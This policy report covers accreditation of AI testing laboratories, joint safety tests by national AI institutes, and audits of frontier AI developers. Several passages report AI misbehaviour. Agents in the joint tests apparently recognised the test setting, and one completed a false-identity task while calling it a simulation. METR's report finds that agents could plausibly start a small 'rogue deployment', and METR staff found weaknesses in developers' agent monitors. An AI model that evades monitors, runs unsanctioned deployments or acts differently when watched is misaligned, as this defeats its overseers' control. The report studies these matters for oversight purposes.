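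Existing notified bodies can begin assessing AI under their current designations if the designating authorities have already checked that they meet the AI Act's main requirements on independence and competence. This condition may be hard to meet, since many of these designations were made before the Act, when authorities had little reason to ask what a notified body knew about AI. The bodies must apply for an AI designation by 28 January 2028.

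It is also unclear whether a certifier that applies by that date can go on assessing AI while it waits for a decision. The article sets a deadline for applying, while an explanatory recital describes the interim power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, which ends at almost the same time. If certifiers have to stop while they wait, device makers could lose them in the last six months before the rules take effect, when they are likely to need them most.

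## Joint tests by national AI institutes

A certifier that relies on AI tests needs results that another laboratory could reproduce. In most industries, laboratories show that they can produce such results through accreditation to ISO/IEC 17025. Whether AI testing is ready for such accreditation depends largely on how closely competent teams agree when they test the same model. The best evidence comes from joint exercises that government AI institutes have run since late 2024.

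### What ISO/IEC 17025 expects

A laboratory must show that it can do each kind of test in its accreditation scope. For a published standard method, such as a helmet drop test, it must show that it performs the method properly. If it invents its own method, it must validate the method by gathering evidence that it suits its purpose. The accreditation standard therefore doesn't rule out AI tests that no committee has approved.

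The laboratory must also estimate the uncertainty of its measurements. In a helmet test, the sources of uncertainty could include errors in the sensor, the drop height and the alignment of the headform. To declare a pass or fail, the laboratory needs a decision rule for results so close to the limit that the uncertainty could change the verdict.

A laboratory that measures lead in water can check its method by testing a reference material, such as a bottle of water containing a known amount of lead. The nearest AI equivalent would be a frozen copy of a model with an agreed score on a fixed test.

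Laboratories must also compare their results with those of others where they can, for example through proficiency testing. The organiser often scores each result as:

*z* = (*x* − *X*) / *σ*

Here *x* is the laboratory's result, *X* is the agreed value and *σ* is the spread the organiser considers acceptable. A score above 3 or below −3 normally calls for an investigation.

### One model, three different scores

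The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. It has published three joint exercises.

| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Languages | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama-3.1 405B | Maths, reading and general knowledge | English, with one test in 14 languages | United States, Britain, Singapore |
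| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Refusing harmful requests | 10 | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia |
| July 2025, fraud and data leaks | Two unnamed models as agents | Handling malicious or risky tasks | 9 | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea |
| July 2025, cybersecurity | Two unnamed open models | Hacking puzzles | English | Britain, the EU, Australia |

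The first exercise came closest to a proficiency test, because three institutes each ran the same tests on the same model. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports the model's scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Singapore's institute recorded 89.9%, Britain's 94.8% and the United States' 96.4%, although all three had given the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step.

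The teams shared their code and read the model's answers together. They traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer from the text and how long it let the model reason. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. If an organiser had set the agreed value at 96% and the acceptable spread at one percentage point, Singapore's *z* score would have gone from −6.1 to 0.2.

The second test, SQuAD 2.0, contains questions about a passage, including some that the passage doesn't answer. The British institute recorded a score of 73.3, the Singaporean institute 77.5 and the American institute 82.7. The British and American margins of error were under half a point, so chance can't explain the gap between their scores. The British and Singaporean teams used basic instructions, while the American team asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent time refining its prompts.

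No team had made a mistake this time. The British score measures how the model responds to a simple request, while the American score is closer to measuring what it can do with help. A certifier would need to decide which of these to measure before comparing laboratories.

### When the grader changes the result

In the second exercise, the institutes translated over 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy and copyright, along with attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A third model graded the answers, as did people fluent in each language. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that the model and the human graders disagreed on 18.9% of labels in Japanese and 15% in Telugu, but on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. They disagreed most often when an answer began with a warning but then gave harmful information,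 and the model accepted it because of the warning.

In Japan's results, people judged 81 of one model's 400 answers to a set of Japanese prompts unacceptable, but the automated grader flagged only 41 of those. The pass rate was therefore about 80% when people graded the answers and 90% when the automated grader did. If the pass mark had been 85%, the model would have failed with human graders and passed with the automated one.

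Translation also changed some of the test items. In Malay, a prompt to "forge" handwriting became a prompt to "copy" it. Canada's reviewers pointed out that a prompt about breaching copyright in T. S. Eliot's work made no sense under Canadian law, because the copyright had expired there.

### Agents are harder to grade

The third exercise tested agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model behaved safely in 33% to 57% of the fraud and data leak tasks, depending on the language, and the other model in 14% to 35%. The better of two automated graders disagreed with people on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other grader on 23% to 41%. With 156 tasks per language, sampling error alone gives a score near 50% a margin of about eight percentage points either way.

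Some of the disagreement was about what counts as safe. When an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask a question, human graders failed it for partial compliance, but some automated graders passed it because it hadn't finished the task. Human graders also disagreed with one another, for example over whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the name.

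The cybersecurity teams changed one setting at a time. The choice of puzzles affected the results most. Changing the prompts or removing one of the agent's tools had no significant effect in the main statistical analysis, though agents often worked around the missing tool. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process barely helped.

Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, had mixed effects. One model's average score on the easier puzzles fell by 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while the other model was much less sensitive. South Korea found no significant effect when it varied the temperature in the fraud and data leak tasks. A laboratory can't assume that a setting is unimportant for one model because it was unimportant for another.

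Results also varied from one attempt to the next. On the easier set of 79 puzzles, one model solved 39 in only some of its ten attempts, and the other model solved 45 in only some. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts but little after that. The fraud and data leak results, however, came from a single run.

Faulty tasks caused some of the models' failures. The instructions for one puzzle called a file "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", which made four of ten attempts fail. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. Some of those puzzles were still solvable, but a laboratory that reported only the scores would have counted its own errors as model failures.

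### What the exercises leave untested

Singapore and South Korea reported a smaller exercise in January 2026. They agreed on the main features of an AI agent and tested whether it leaked sensitive data in 12 routine tasks, such as preparing for a new employee's arrival (Singapore AISI and Korea AISI, 2026). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found no published exercise by the wider network after July 2025.

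In a proficiency test, each laboratory does the whole measurement. Most institutes in the second exercise only translated prompts and graded answers that Singapore had generated, so that exercise tested graders more than laboratories. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of the three exercises. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third, but Singapore ran them. It isn't clear whether Kenya and Canada chose these roles, but an accreditor couldn't conclude from them that either institute can run a test from start to finish.

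The network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), published its first guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. It advises them to score every model in the same way, but to let prompts differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance, and to check automated graders against human judgement on a representative sample. The guidance doesn't cover agents, attempts to break safeguards or the interpretation of results. In *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute expects the network's next guidance to pay particular attention to agents.

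### Two laboratories and a pass mark

Suppose a certifier requires a model to pass 80% of a 200-item test. Laboratory A records 168 passes (84%) and laboratory B records 156 (78%). The model earns a certificate if the developer hires A but not if it hires B.

If each laboratory had drawn its own random items from a large pool, the standard error of each result would be √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the pass rate and *n* the number of items. This gives 2.6 points for A and 2.9 for B, and the standard error of the gap is √(2.6² + 2.9²), or 3.9 points. If the laboratories' results differed only by chance, the gap would be within about 7.7 points 95% of the time, so a gap of six points would not be unusual.

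But the laboratories used the same items, so luck in choosing them affected both equally. The model might, for example, always pass 132 items, always fail 8 and have an even chance on the other 60. If the laboratories followed the same procedure, the gap between their scores would then have a standard deviation of √(2 × 60 × 0.5 × 0.5), or 5.5 items, and would stay within about 11 items, or 5.4 points, 95% of the time. The actual gap is 12 items, so the laboratories have some reason to compare their prompts, settings and graders. They would have a stronger reason if the model's results varied on fewer items.

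Two laboratories can reach opposite verdicts even when they follow identical procedures. If the model's long-run pass rate on these items were exactly 80%, they would disagree about half the time. A stricter rule could require 95% confidence that the model would pass more than 80% of the whole pool. That would take at least 170 passes out of 200, so the model would fail at both laboratories. This rule protects users, but some models whose true pass rate is above 80% would also fail.

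A longer test would narrow the margin of error. At a pass rate of 80%, the margin is about 5.5 points either way with 200 items, and reducing it to one point takes roughly 6,100. But more items won't correct for a lenient grader. Japan's graders were ten points apart on the same set of answers.

### Why face recognition is easier

Accredited laboratories already test some AI, including face recognition software. The basic test uses pairs of photographs, and the laboratory knows whether each pair shows the same person. It counts how often the software matches two different people and how often it fails to match two pictures of one person. No grader has to interpret the software's answers, and running the same version on the same photographs with the same settings should normally give the same result.

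Laboratories also test presentation attack detection, which is meant to stop someone from fooling a camera with a photograph or mask. ISO/IEC 30107-3 sets out how to report the share of attacks that succeed with each type of fake and the share of genuine users the software rejects. Reporting each type separately prevents good results against paper photographs from hiding poor results against masks. The American laboratory iBeta does this testing under ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation from NVLAP, a programme run by the US standards agency NIST.

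These tests have limits too. If none of 150 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 2%. Making a convincing mask takes skill, so two laboratories may present attacks of different quality. The standard also doesn't cover attackers who bypass the camera and feed a fake video into the software. But a laboratory can state what it tested and which fakes it used, and an accreditor can watch the tests. Whether the software may be used on the public is a separate legal question.

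Published methods exist for a few other kinds of AI. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) lists international specifications for measuring how accurately a system classifies items and how well neural networks withstand disturbances, as well as an Indian standard for rating fairness. An accreditor could add narrow methods like these to a laboratory's scope.

No general accreditation scheme seems to exist yet for laboratories that test language models or agents. An accreditor could reasonably start with tests that have fixed questions and clear answers, since the American and Singaporean institutes got almost the same GSM8K score after correcting their code. The results on agents provide much less basis for accreditation.

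### Agreement can still be misleading

If a model saw the test questions during training, every laboratory may record the same inflated score, so agreement between laboratories doesn't show that a score is valid. NAAIMES recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce this risk. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that NIST's new AI Technology Evaluation grades models on exclusive data. Google DeepMind has piloted tests in cryptographically secure environments, which *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) presents as a way to build trust in results on proprietary benchmarks. However, secrecy makes it harder to compare results between laboratories, because every laboratory that receives the questions could leak them.

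Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In the third exercise, an agent agreed to create a false identity and submit an application for a US Social Security number, then described the task as a simulation and urged responsible use. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven English cases in which agents seemed aware that the setting wasn't real. Test results could be too pessimistic if an agent does harm because it thinks nobody will be hurt, or too optimistic if it behaves well because it suspects that someone is watching. Repeating the test wouldn't reveal either error if the model recognised it every time.

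A model can also appear safe because it is incompetent. Annotators labelled many Telugu answers harmless because the answers were irrelevant to the question. In the fraud tests, technical failures made it difficult to tell whether an agent would still be safe once it could use its tools properly. A later model might understand the request and carry it out.

Finally, test conditions may differ from real use. In the third exercise, one simulated search tool rejected commands that the real service accepts, so agents that used them correctly got errors. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that people mostly use applications built on models, while much of the research tests the models alone. A hospital's chatbot has its own instructions, data and filters, so a score for the underlying model may be a poor measure of how safe the chatbot's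 advice is. ISO/IEC 17025 requires a method to suit its intended use, so an accreditor could refuse a test that doesn't predict what the customer wants to know, even if every laboratory performs it identically.

### Whether to standardise now

Critics of early standards worry that they would freeze poor methods. The British government shared this concern when it chose to begin with auditors' skills, and the institutes' experience supports it. In February 2025, human graders could see the automated grader's verdicts, and Japan warned that this might bias them. By July the institutes had separated human grading from automated grading and added a second automated grader. A laboratory accredited for the February method would have had to revalidate its work within months or keep using the worse version. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that doubts about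 the science persist even as Anthropic and OpenAI expand their work with outside evaluators.

But the institutes found these problems by comparing their results. Singapore might not have noticed the fault in its maths test if Britain and the United States hadn't run the same one. Comparison also doesn't require a single approved method, because a proficiency test can let each laboratory use its own. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, call for countries to coordinate their evaluations so that the evidence is comparable and others can review it.

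This is a good argument for standardising records and comparisons first. Laboratories could agree now to keep their logs and to report the exact model version, prompts, settings, number of attempts and grader. Those records would still be useful if the tests changed. The case for fixing pass marks for agents is much weaker, because graders disagree on as many as two tasks in five.

Comparisons also need safeguards, because teams that see one another's scores are more likely to check an outlier for mistakes than results that agree, and so could settle on a shared error. The network discussed having institutes register their methods before testing. Institutes could also submit their first results before seeing anyone else's, and publish those alongside the corrected ones, as Singapore did with its 89.9%.

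## Audits of frontier AI developers

Outside evaluators already examine the companies that build the most capable models, even though laboratories can't yet score AI agents consistently. The developer usually decides whom to invite, what to show them and how long they have. No organisation accredits these evaluators. Brundage and colleagues called for an accreditation programme in January 2026, but nobody seems to have started one since.

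### Who does the examining

Britain's AI Security Institute and America's Center for AI Standards and Innovation have both tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. Most governments are less well equipped to do this. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries in 2026 and found most of them stronger on institutions than on evaluating AI or verifying companies' claims about it.

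The private evaluators, such as Apollo Research, are mostly nonprofits. METR is the best documented of them, and studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026, 12 of them in partnership with developers. The other three covered the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, without their developers' involvement. In January, Brundage and colleagues knew of no Chinese model that outsiders had tested before its release.

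OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models. A competitor has the expertise and computing power for this work, but it also has an interest in the result.

### What evaluators see and what they may publish

Most evaluators can only send a model requests and read its answers, as any customer can. A few can also see the model's chain of thought (the text in which it works through a problem before answering) or test a version without its safety filters. Evaluators very rarely get access to a model's internal workings or training data. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that the access an evaluator receives shapes its entire method.

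Evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks to do their work, and sometimes get only days. Brundage and colleagues describe developers who limit how many requests an evaluator can send, or who switch to a weaker version of the model when their servers are busy without telling the evaluator. Developers often decline to promise that they won't train on the evaluator's questions.

Evaluators and developers negotiate nearly all of these terms in confidential contracts. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of leading developers, recommends third-party assessments "where appropriate", which lets its members decide when to use them. Some companies don't name their evaluators. Google DeepMind, for example, often mentions outside testing without saying who did it.

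In June, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied the final model, a version without its usual restrictions, and raw chains of thought. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. METR discloses this at the top of the page, but readers can't know how the summary would have differed without the approval requirement.

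### The pilot with four companies

METR had obtained better terms in February and March 2026, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, along with private information about how staff used and monitored them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that agents inside these companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. The report also concludes that the agents couldn't yet have made such a deployment very hard to shut down.

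METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one that no company could veto. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made only minor changes. But any company could have left the pilot silently before approving the release of its private information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company joined and withdrew. The companies could also redact their information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

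METR is unusually frank about how its relationships with AI companies affect its reporting. It takes no money from them, though it uses large amounts of free access to their models, but it still softened its account a little to keep their cooperation. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, avoided inviting comparisons between companies, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

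Evaluators do publish criticism. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI that automates AI research and found that the company's report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used a model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, among other things. METR also noted that the report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, and that METR hadn't reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out.

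The developer still decides whether such a review takes place. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern the company, may request an outside review of its risk reports. The Trust hadn't requested one for the August 2026 report when thezvi (2026) discussed that report in *Anthropic Risk Report*. METR later reviewed two sections of the report, according to METR's *Updates*.

METR has also tested companies' internal controls. One of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. These exercises are closer to an unannounced factory visit than to a document review, since the evaluator can see how well a safeguard works against a determined attacker. METR ran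 a second assessment of several companies' risks between August and October.

### The EU's code of practice

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside evaluation of frontier models. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show they comply with the AI Act. Many leading developers have signed it, but Meta and the Chinese companies had not by January 2026.

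Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to have independent external evaluators test their riskiest models, and to let outsiders keep studying those models once they are on the market. A developer can skip the external test if the new model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched properly (the code's example is a public call open for 20 working days) and found no qualified evaluator.

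Under the code, a qualified evaluator has expertise in the relevant risk, experience testing models, and adequate information security. The developer decides whether a candidate meets these criteria, although the EU's AI Office can question the choice when it enforces the Act. By contrast, a notified body needs a public authority's approval before it can assess face recognition systems, which are far less powerful than the models covered by the code.

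A developer could accept a friendly evaluator with weak credentials, or interpret "qualified" so strictly that nobody is available. An accreditor would make both harder by producing an independent list of qualified evaluators.

### A standard from the evaluators themselves

Eight organisations, including METR, SecureBio and the research institute RAND, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. Its first standard, AEF-1, covers the terms of an evaluation rather than its methods. Evaluators must disclose who they are, what they examined, what the developer didn't let them see, any limits on what they may publish, and any conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Their payment can't depend on the results, and they choose their own methods and criteria instead of just confirming the developer's.

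AEF-1 would let a reader give less weight to the GPT-5.6 Sol summary because OpenAI had the right to approve it, or notice that an evaluator had only three days. It doesn't establish that the evaluator is competent. The organisations that apply the standard also helped to write it (METR mentions its own role on its *Careers* page), and no outside body certifies that they follow it. Brundage and colleagues suggest that funders pay independent watchdogs to check.

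### Four levels of assurance

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January to promote outside audits (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder puts its initial funding at $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage writes that the institute plans to run pilots but doesn't intend to become a regular auditor.

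Brundage and colleagues published a proposal that month for auditors to examine the whole company. A developer runs many models at once, including research versions, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor could correctly find that the public chatbot is well controlled and miss a riskier system that only staff can use. Good filters on the chatbot also give little protection if a thief can copy the model and run it without them.

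Brundage and colleagues grade audits of frontier AI developers by AI Assurance Level (AAL). The level indicates how much the auditor has verified independently, so an auditor conducting a high-AAL audit could conclude with great confidence that a company is unsafe.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | What it still takes on trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, plus some internal documents | Most of the company's own statements | $300,000–600,000 |
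| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Several systems, test logs, safety records and staff from different teams | That unsampled areas resemble the sampled ones, and that the company isn't actively deceiving it | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, and any process or decision | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
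| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything, including hardware, with inspections at short notice | That nobody has invented a wholly new way to cheat, and that well-studied cryptography is sound | Several million dollars a year |

Suppose a developer says that its new model can't help a novice carry out a serious cyberattack, and that its safety team approved the release. An AAL-1 auditor would spend a few weeks running its own hacking tests and read the approval document. The auditor would trust the developer's statement that customers will get the same model the auditor tested.

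At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat a sample of the company's tests and ask the people involved how the approval really happened. It would also compare statistical patterns in the public model's answers with those of the model it had examined. These checks would probably expose a company that reported only its best results, but could easily miss a second, more dangerous model that nobody mentioned. An AAL-3 auditor would look for that model by comparing the company's records of its training runs with the amount of computing it had used. At AAL-4, the auditor would check the chips themselves in case those records were forged.

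Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They count METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) among the first AAL-1 audits. For that review, METR read the full and redacted drafts of Anthropic's argument that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR's pilot with the four companies looked beyond single models, as AAL-2 requires, but it covered only a month and relied largely on what the companies chose to supply, so it seems to fall between the first two levels.

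### Why the top two levels are out of reach

An auditor at AAL-3 or above must be confident it has seen everything important. This is difficult because small acts can have large consequences. For example, an engineer can switch off a filter in moments, and an employee can carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick.

Accounting for computing power would help auditors rule out large secret training runs. If a company's chips could do 100 units of work in a month and reliable records explain 97 of them, a secret run can't have used more than three. But three units might be enough to remove a model's safeguards, and the limit holds only if the records are accurate. Brundage and colleagues also suggest rewarding whistleblowers, who may know about a secret run firsthand.

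Secrecy is another obstacle, because companies often guard most closely the evidence that outsiders most need. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model, but they need far too much computing for frontier systems. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried running tests inside a sealed section of a chip, so that neither side sees the other's secrets, but only on small models that weren't in commercial use.

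The higher levels also require constant monitoring, because a company could change its systems an hour after an inspection. Brundage and colleagues thought that, with large investments, AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but they called both dates uncertain.

### Conclusions that lapse

Brundage and colleagues want each audit conclusion to name the facts it depends on, such as the model version, its safety settings and how customers access it. If one of those facts changed materially, the conclusion would be downgraded or suspended until the auditor reassessed it. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is not tied to particular models in this way.

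Auditors wouldn't have to repeat every check in every audit. They could review a company's governance once or twice a year, examine training runs and releases as they happen, and use software to monitor the public product for changes. If a developer gave its chatbot the power to send emails, for example, the finding about misuse might lapse while the finding about the board's oversight remained valid.

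Someone still has to decide which changes make an audit lapse. Financial auditors have rules of thumb for how large an error matters to investors, but there is no agreed threshold for how much more capable a model must become before an old audit no longer applies. At AAL-1, the auditor would also depend on the company to report most changes. A lapse clause would then penalise honest developers more than secretive ones, unless outsiders could detect changes themselves. An early tool, stampr-AI, is meant to detect them by checking whether a model's pattern of answers has shifted.

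### The proposed accreditation programme

An auditor would start with a basic credential in AI systems, audit methods and ethics. Further endorsements would cover specialities such as capability testing, information security or biological risks. Organisations could gain accreditation if they employed enough qualified people and had a sound quality-control system. People without credentials could still do limited technical jobs on an audit, which would let newcomers gain experience.

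In conventional terms, the credentials for individuals would be certification of persons, and only those for organisations would be accreditation. Accreditation matters because a firm with certified experts can still assign the wrong people, rush the work or give in to a client.

Brundage and colleagues want the evaluators to set up the programme themselves. That would be quick, but at first the same few organisations would write the requirements, train the candidates and seek accreditation. Europe's accreditors also evaluate one another, but under EU law and with the European Commission's oversight.

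### The accounting board as a model

Brundage and colleagues propose supervising the auditors through a body like the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of companies listed in the United States. Congress created the PCAOB in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had been earning about $27 million a year from Enron for consulting, slightly more than the $25 million it earned for the audit.

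The PCAOB is a private nonprofit, but accounting firms must register with it before auditing a listed company. The board writes auditing standards and can fine firms or ban them from auditing listed companies. It inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years if they audit fewer. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, appoints the board's members and approves its standards and budget. Most of the board's funding comes from a levy on listed companies and brokers, so it doesn't depend on fees from the firms it inspects.

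The board's inspectors choose individual audits, read the working papers and question the people who did the work to check whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion. This is closer to testing results than EA's review of an accreditor's procedures is. The board also publishes part of each inspection report, whereas EA's evaluation reports are confidential.

In 2023, the inspectors judged that auditors had too little evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits inspected. The rate fell to 39% in 2024, and from 26% to 20% at the four largest firms. These rates overstate the problem across all audits because inspectors deliberately pick risky ones, and an audit with too little evidence can still reach the right answer. But the inspections show that large, experienced firms with strict standards often fall short.

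Some evidence also suggests that inspection improves audits. Some governments, including China's until 2022, refused to let the board inspect auditors on their territory, even those with clients listed in the United States. A 2016 study by the accounting researcher Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors of foreign companies with American listings. Auditors the board could inspect gave more warnings that a client might fail, reported more weaknesses in clients' financial controls, and had clients who manipulated their earnings less than those it could not. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ from others in ways that also affect audits, so this evidence is weaker than the Gujarat trial, though the findings are consistent.

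The board has had failures of its own. KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, hired some of the board's staff and obtained confidential lists of audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG partners then reviewed the work on those audits before the inspectors arrived. In 2019 the firm paid a $50 million penalty to settle charges over this and over cheating in training exams. An AI oversight body would be especially vulnerable to such leaks, because the few people qualified to inspect AI auditors would also be those the auditors most wanted to hire.

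The board's political support is uncertain too. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it and given its work to the SEC. The Senate dropped that provision and the board survived into 2026, but its chair left in July 2025 at the request of the SEC's new chair. To keep the AI body from depending on one government, Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments appoint members of its board and that no single source provide most of its money. They also want many of the board members to come from outside the AI and auditing industries.

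The accounting board also does several jobs that Europe divides among standards bodies, accreditors and regulators. Combining them makes it easier to correct a bad standard quickly, which would be valuable in AI. But it also gives the people inspecting auditors a reason to defend the standards they wrote.

An auditor of frontier AI developers would have fewer clients than auditors in other fields, who often treat a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees as a threat to their independence. If its only clients were six frontier developers paying equal fees, each would provide about 17% of its fees, which is above both limits. To stay below them, the auditor would need other work or a different source of money.

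### Whether there are enough experts

The number of people needed depends on the level of audit. Suppose a full-time expert costs $500,000 a year, including overheads. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million, which pays for two years of one expert's time, so auditing ten developers once a year would take about 20 people. A field with a few hundred specialists could manage that. Continuous audits of the same ten developers, at $5 million a year each, would take 100 people, which is probably more than the field could spare.

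Because evaluators specialise, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor hire experts from other organisations and take responsibility for the whole audit. They also suggest training academics, who already have many of the technical skills. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but more money won't quickly produce people who have led an audit. A law that required many audits at once would encourage quick, shallow ones.

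### Who would gain from entry barriers

Mandatory audits could protect the largest developers from competition, because a half-million-dollar fee that is trivial for them would be a serious expense for a startup. The proposal limits this problem by covering only companies whose systems are within about a year of the best available, and it exempts most companies that build products on someone else's model. But a small firm that greatly extends a frontier model's abilities would count as a developer, and it could reasonably ask for a cheaper audit that relies on an existing audit of the original model.

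Accreditation could protect established auditors in the same way. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found in 2011 that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing listed companies after the 2002 accounting reform. Those that left had tended to do poorer work than those that stayed, and their former clients got stricter audits from their new auditors. The reform therefore seems to have removed mostly weak firms. AI has far fewer auditors, and a small newcomer may have the best method for a new risk, so the rule that lets unaccredited specialists work under an accredited lead is important.

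### Liability

Victims might sue an auditor, and so might the developer if a critical report hurt its share price. Small nonprofits might therefore sensibly refuse to audit the most dangerous systems, even though those systems most need auditing.

Brundage and colleagues propose a "safe harbour" that would protect auditors who acted in good faith and followed recognised practice. They warn against protecting both the auditor and the developer, because then nobody would be liable. TÜV Rheinland would have struggled to claim such protection over PIP, because checking the supply of raw materials was a routine step in its audits. AI audits have few routine steps, so courts would find it harder to decide whether an auditor had followed recognised practice.

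Without a new law, developers could promise not to suspend the accounts of researchers who break the terms of service to test safeguards, and not to retaliate against those who publish what they find.

### Secrecy

Giving more outsiders access to an unreleased model increases the risk of a leak. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about a private model, and they refer to it by a codename. Even so, METR reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

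Companies already share secrets under controlled conditions when they negotiate a merger or have their accounts audited. A developer can let auditors work only on its premises and its computers, or give each auditor only part of the information. The second method protects secrets but limits what auditors can understand, because an auditor who sees only one system may miss a risk that arises from two systems working together.

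Secrecy also limits what the public learns. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that evaluators state explicitly what they tested for and in what context. Some details, such as methods for getting past a model's safeguards, are too dangerous to publish. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the company's board, and sometimes to regulators, and publishing a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. That confirmation means little unless the auditor can refuse to give it. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company withholds evidence without a good reason, as financial auditors do.

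### Standards too young to accredit against

An accreditor needs criteria for judging evaluators, but the joint tests by national institutes showed that evaluation methods are unsettled. Brundage and colleagues therefore want standards that state what an audit must achieve but allow the methods to change.

Parts of an evaluator's work are stable enough to assess now, even without agreement on how to score an agent. An accreditor could check whether the evaluator discloses conflicts of interest, keeps its records, protects confidential material and sends people with the right expertise. It could also check whether the evaluator had the right to publish without the developer's approval.

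Judging the quality of the conclusions is harder, but METR's criticism of Anthropic's survey suggests that it is possible without a pass mark. METR didn't need a standard for AI that automates research to see that the evidence was too weak for the conclusion. Another evaluator might have disagreed. Brundage and colleagues propose measuring how often auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence, and an accreditor could do this before accrediting any of them.

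## American proposals to license private AI verifiers

Nobody accredits the organisations that evaluate frontier AI developers, but American legislators have proposed that government license them. Most of these proposals resemble the "regulatory markets" described in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, who was then at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic.

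### How a regulatory market works

The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of serious accidents for self-driving cars. Private regulators, which can be companies or nonprofits, work out how to achieve it. They write technical requirements, build testing tools and sell this service to the companies they oversee. Those companies must buy from a licensed regulator but can choose which one. The government tests the regulators and can restrict, suspend or revoke the licence of any that fail.

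Clark and Hadfield think that legislators know too little about AI, and move too slowly, to write detailed rules for it. Under their proposal, every licensed private regulator must show that it achieves the outcome set by government, so that in theory regulators compete only on the cost and convenience of achieving it, not on how well they protect the public. Their later paper, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), describes the private regulator's main task as turning the government's outcomes into technical requirements.

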